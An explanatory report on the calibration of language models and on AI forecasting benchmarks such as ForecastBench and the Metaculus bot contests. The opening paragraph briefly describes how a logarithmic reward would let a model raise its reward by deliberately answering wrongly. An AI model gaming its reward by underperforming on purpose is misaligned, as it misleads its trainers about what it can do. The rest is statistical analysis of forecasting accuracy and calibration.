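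If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, a model can earn a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly. The expected reward for an honest 50% would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score prevents this because its penalty has an upper limit.

Damani and colleagues report that their method improved both accuracy and calibration, while ordinary training with right-or-wrong rewards made calibration worse. A test of a related method suggests that the gains may shrink on unfamiliar material. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) describes a small model trained on trivia questions with a Brier reward. Its calibration error appears to have been about 16 points on trivia and 33 on school mathematics problems, which were not in its training.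 Unlike Damani and colleagues' reward, this one had no separate point for a right answer, so the result is only indirect evidence about their method.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees had also improved mostly on tasks close to the ones they practised. The Brier reward also needs questions whose answers a program can check, which leaves out much of what people ask chatbots. Researchers are still changing the formula. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning to the confidence it states in its answer.

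### Calibration errors on a very hard exam

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) has 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 experts, and Scale AI published models' calibration errors on it along with their accuracy. This calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than in expected calibration error. In August 2025 it ranged from 34 to 89 points across 33 models, none of which got much more than a quarter of the questions right.

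For its exam, Scale AI considered only questions that several leading models had failed or had answered no better than chance. Critics of the laboratory quizzes had objected to a much milder form of this selection. The exam results therefore show that models can be extremely overconfident, but provide little evidence of how often they are.

Accuracy also limits the calibration error. A model that always claims certainty has an error of 90 if it gets 10% right, but only 40 if it gets 60% right. But the calibration errors of the best models of 2025 differed far more than accuracy can explain. One got 20% right with an error of 34, and another got 22% right with an error of 72. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) reports that a model's size and design can also affect how well it expresses confidence.

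Those results do not cover any model from the second half of 2026. For newer models, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 61.4% of answers right, and Scale Labs lists Gemini 4 Argon at 53.2% on a version of the exam called Diamond. Neither figure measures calibration. If Claude Opus 5.5 claimed to be certain of every answer, its calibration error would be about 39 points, which is lower than that of almost every 2025 model, even if it were no better at judging its own answers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the center's dashboard, which tracks miscalibration on the exam. The dashboard and the companies' system cards may contain current figures, but until someone has checked them, the calibration of the late-2026 models is best treated as unknown.

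### Testing a program instead of a person

A model's training data may include both the questions and the answers of a psychologist's quiz, which a student is unlikely to have memorised. To avoid this, researchers can write new questions, as Cash and colleagues did with the university quiz, or keep some questions private. Even private questions become a less reliable measure of difficulty over time, because a later model's training data may include the same facts from other sources.

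A small change to a prompt can affect every answer a model gives. Wording matters for people too, as the experiments with ranges showed. Models often change their answers when a user asks them to reconsider, and how often depends on how the request is phrased. A calibration curve therefore describes a model under a particular prompt. A company that adds an instruction such as "be concise" to its chatbot can't assume that an old curve still applies.

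Researchers can ask a model the same question in many separate conversations to see how much of its error is noise that averaging would remove. They can't do this with people, who remember their earlier answers. According to the survey *Safeguarding large language models*, combining several lines of reasoning has improved calibration, and so has combining differently worded prompts. Epstein and colleagues show that if their tunnel theory is right, many narrow ranges for the same question can be combined into one of the correct width. A 90% range would run from the 5th percentile of the lower ends to the 95th percentile of the upper ends.

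Repeating questions can also make a small test look like a large one. A chatbot that answers 22 questions 100 times each produces 2,200 answers, but they cover only 22 facts. If three of the questions happen to be misleading, the chatbot may get them wrong in all 100 runs. Another 1,000 runs would give a more precise score on the same 22 questions without correcting for their unlucky selection.

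## Language models as forecasters of real events, 2024 to 2026

A chatbot asked for the chance that a party would win last year's election may recall the result instead of forecasting it. Metaculus (2026) gives this as a reason why FutureEval, its continuing test of AI forecasters, uses questions that haven't been settled yet.

A developer who wants to compare ten versions of a system can't wait months to see whether each one's forecasts were right. Many developers therefore test a model on past events, giving it only the information available before a certain date and asking what happened next. Hindustan Times reports that forecasting startups use such tests to see how new instructions would have changed a system's predictions. Human forecasters can't be tested this way because they can't forget outcomes they already know.

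### How replayed events leak answers

The answer to a forecasting question may be in the model's training data or in the material the model receives with the question, two risks that the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes. Using only events from after the model's training cutoff reduces the first risk. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) controlled for cutoffs in this way but still could not rule out contamination.

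Search tools create the second risk, because a web page dated before an election may include a paragraph added afterwards. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a filter meant to remove such material before it reaches the forecasting model. The filter is built on a language model, so it can miss some of this material.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) offers a simple model of the damage. If w is the strength of the leak, then

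leaky forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

where the outcome is 1 or 0. If the model has memorised the answer, w is 1. If it has only picked up hints, w is somewhere between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model with no leaked information gives 20% to each of 100 events, and 20 of them happen. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.16. A leak of w = 0.5 moves each forecast halfway to the outcome, to 60% for the 20 events that happen and 10% for the 80 that don't. The Brier score drops to 0.04. Most of the improvement comes from the 20 events that happened despite the low forecast, and a leak adds almost nothing on questions where the original forecast was already close to the outcome. A low average rate of leakage can therefore still badly distort a test.

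The leak also distorts the calibration curve. Every event given a 60% probability happened and no event given 10% did, so the model looks underconfident. A developer who corrected for this would make the forecasts more extreme, and therefore overconfident on live questions, where there is no leak. A replay of past questions can also hide existing overconfidence.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

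The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, also runs ForecastBench, which tests AI systems on questions whose answers are not yet known. Half of the 500 questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

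In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values for submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

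Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill in some ways. Dataset questions reward looking up figures and calculating base rates, which language models do quickly, while market questions often concern one-off events.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that the human forecasts in this comparison come from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions have settled. The AI systems answered different questions, so the two Brier scores cannot be compared directly. For market questions, ForecastBench instead measures how much each forecaster beat the market price on the day forecasts were due. The superforecasters scored 0.083 against the market's 0.100, an advantage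 of 0.017. Cassi's system had an advantage of 0.022 on its own questions.

This comparison is valid only if beating the market by 0.02 was about as hard in 2026 as in 2024. Even if it was, the two advantages differ by only 0.005, while the 95% interval around each is more than 0.03 wide. The institute warns that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable over time, and that its results are more consistent with parity than with a lead for AI. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December, so the claim still depends on the forecasts from 2024.

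The published scores are also hard to compare over time. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters ahead on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. Dominus found that the score fell because the pool of questions had become harder.

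### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the claim of parity a few days after it appeared. Its *Not So Fast* argues that superforecasters made the 2024 forecasts mostly alone and hardly updated them. The objection is serious because randomly assigned teams had clearly beaten people working alone in the intelligence tournament. It suggests that ForecastBench underrates superforecasters at their best, though it doesn't show that AI systems would lose to them.

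Good Judgment also complained that some market questions were effectively dataset questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Governments and companies usually need forecasts of events for which there is much less data.

Its third objection was that AI systems might be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. That is suspicious but not conclusive, because about half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where almost any sensible forecaster would agree with the market.

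Dominus found a better test by calculating the score of a forecaster who just repeats the price shown:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have done better by copying the market price. Most other systems also did badly. Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the due date, which was more accurate than the older price the forecasters had seen. After correction for multiple comparisons, 442 sets were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

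Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat the market when tested alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus defends testing them this way on the grounds that others had singled them out before the analysis. This defence is good for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi's system, which drew attention because it topped the same leaderboard.

The superforecasters had also seen the market price, and some mentioned it in their explanations, but they seem to have added more information to it than ordinary language models do. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the little-known group Vaticinus Research, reports that leading models added almost no information to market prices over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and that superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round available.

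Copying market prices is a sensible way to forecast, but it makes a calibration record hard to interpret. A system that does this will be about as well calibrated as the market, so its record is little evidence of how it would do on a question that no market covers, such as whether a company's own project will finish on time. Without the price, the baseline models were barely better than someone who always says 50%. The top systems would probably lose less accuracy without it, because they had research tools that the baseline models lacked.

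The Financial Times tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, and Good Judgment reports that it matched the market without beating it. The system's explanation for one forecast cited heavy reliance on market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better in September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% probability while the market probability was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast can't show that certainty was justified.

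### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs contests in which AI systems, or bots, answer the same new questions as a team of ten professional forecasters. This compares the bots with new human forecasts, which they can't see or copy. The professionals have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another. The bots answer in the last hour and a half.

To choose the bot team, Metaculus takes the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so that luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. On those questions, the bot team's score is

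100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Metaculus and Wilson, 2026) gives the averages below. The last column converts each average to the probability that the bots would typically give the actual outcome when the professionals gave it 70%.

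| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots, when professionals say 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 70% |

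The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four Metaculus contests, then almost closed the gap with professionals in less than a year. In its July reply, Good Judgment could still say that professionals had won every contest by a large margin, because Metaculus didn't publish the spring results until that September.

Individual bots also improved. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, but in summer only four did. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. In August, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had cautioned that such results were more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

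### No significant difference is not equality

The summer result had a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the bots and the professionals were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would appear 93.5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 93.5% chance that the bots are as good as the professionals. A contest with very few questions would usually show no significant difference, even between an expert and a beginner.

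The summer gap of 0.26 points, with a p-value of 0.935, implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the table. The bots might be six points worse than the professionals or six points better. The spring contest is stronger evidence that the teams are close because its interval was narrower, even though its average gap was further from zero.

To show that two forecasters are practically equal, a researcher has to decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then check whether the whole interval falls within that limit. The spring result barely passes with a limit of five points and fails with a limit of two, while the summer result fails with either. Narrowing the summer interval to two points either way would take about ten times as many questions.

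In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, a split that would be rare if each team were equally likely to win each question. The average difference between the teams was still near zero because many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots seemed to do better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, but Metaculus warns that there were too few of each type to be confident of this.

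### Equal accuracy with different calibration

ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests mainly compare accuracy. Two forecasters can be equally accurate while one is well calibrated and the other is not. Suppose half of a set of events happen, and two systems forecast them:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities given | 30% or 70%, equally often | 10% or 90%, equally often |
| Hit rates | 30% and 70% | 25% and 75% |
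| Calibration term | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0.0625 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A contest scored in this way would be a tie, even though A is well calibrated and the events to which B gives 90% happen only 75% of the time. Correcting B's probabilities would improve its score to 0.1875 and make it the better forecaster. A system that matches superforecasters' scores may therefore still state probabilities that need correcting before use.

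Metaculus says FutureEval assesses calibration as well as accuracy, but calibration curves for the best systems of 2026 are much harder to find than rankings. The available evidence mostly suggests that calibration is a weakness. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) reports that leading models were less well calibrated than market prices in Prophet Arena, a 2025 test on unsettled prediction-market questions. Existing systems often have calibration problems, according to the survey of forecasting agents, and the forecaster who works with Preseen writes that agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning. These sources do not give a hit rate for the systems that nearly tied with the professionals.

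KalshiBench, a 300-question test from December 2025, measured calibration directly. Its results describe the models available at the time, and developers have since released several newer generations. Its comparison of models with superforecasters is weak because the superforecasters had answered different questions.

Differences in difficulty and base rates would be enough to make such a comparison misleading, as with the two doctors whose patients had different rates of disease. The comparison would also be misleading if one score included later revisions and the other was for a single answer.

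Luck also adds more to the expected calibration error of a short record than of a long one, so a model tested on 300 questions can look worse than a person with thousands of forecasts even if both are perfectly calibrated. To compare them fairly, a researcher would have to give both the same questions on the same day.

### Correcting a system with Platt scaling

If a system has a long enough record, its users can correct its probabilities. A common method is Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt. It uses the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds:

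logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

The corrected probability p′ then comes from

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b

Researchers choose the a and b that would have given the best score on settled questions. An a below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and an a above 1 pushes them away. If b is zero, the method is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. Changing b moves all the forecasts up or down, which helps if a system overestimates the probability of both likely and unlikely events.

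| Original forecast | a = 0.7, b = 0 | a = 0.7, b = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 8% |
| 20% | 27% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 73% | 64% |
| 95% | 89% | 84% |

The 95% forecast has odds of 19 to 1 and a logit of 2.94. Multiplying the logit by 0.7 gives 2.06, which corresponds to a probability of 89%.

Metaculus tried Platt scaling on bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025. It improved their Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The first figure is about as large as the superforecasters' advantage over the market price on ForecastBench. A calibration term of 0.016 corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between stated probability and hit rate. The improvement alone doesn't show whether the bots were overconfident or underconfident.

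Platt scaling never changes the order of the forecasts if b is fixed and a is positive, so it can't help a system tell likely events from unlikely ones. It also relies on the new questions resembling the old ones. About two-thirds of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions in spring 2026 settled as "no". A system that overestimates the chance of "yes" on such questions would get a negative b, which could make its forecasts too low on a set where most answers are "yes". Builders of the spring bots disagreed about whether to apply such corrections.

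### How long a system's record lasts

An AI system can keep its name while its developer replaces the language model, the instructions or the search tool, whereas a superforecaster who joins a new platform is still the same person. Metaculus let outside developers update their bots during the spring contest, so one bot's score may cover several systems. Cassi AI also kept refining its system between January and July.

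Metaculus's own bots provide some evidence about which changes matter, because Metaculus kept their instructions the same and left each bot unchanged for the season. They competed against one another on points for accuracy, with higher scores being better:

- GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 when set to reason at length and 4.6 on its standard setting. All eight models that Metaculus tested in both ways did better with more reasoning.
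- A newer model was not always better. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 with long reasoning, and the much older o3 scored 8.5, though the gaps between these and GPT-5.1 could be luck.
- Eleven bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools. Their scores were close enough for luck to explain the differences.

Changing one setting can therefore matter more than moving to a new version. However, these scores measure accuracy, and a change could alter calibration without affecting accuracy.

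Track records also take time to build. ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding a new system to its main leaderboard, and by then the developer may have changed the system. A developer can build a record faster by running one fixed version on thousands of open questions at once, which no person could do. But the forecasts still can't be scored until the outcomes are known, and many of the questions will depend on the same events.

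An unchanged system also becomes outdated, because the world changes after its training data end. A search tool can supply only some of the missing information. ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate question difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff.

A forecaster's record on one kind of question may also not hold for another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI systems now match or beat the best people on standard forecasting questions. But it reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found models significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if a certain party won an election. Experts at the institute thought AI systems were still worse than superforecasters at these. A record may be a poor guide to forecasts of AI progress too, since the best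 people and the best AI systems have both underestimated it year after year.

Developers can check whether a model's old calibration record still applies to a new version, without waiting for outcomes, by giving both versions the same few hundred open questions and comparing their probabilities. If the two rarely differ by more than a point or two, the old calibration curve should still be a good guide for questions of that kind. Small differences matter most near 0% and 100%, because a change from 97% to 99% cuts the stated chance of being wrong by two-thirds. If the versions often differ by 20 points, the new one needs its own record, and any Platt scaling fitted to the old one may make the new one's calibration worse.
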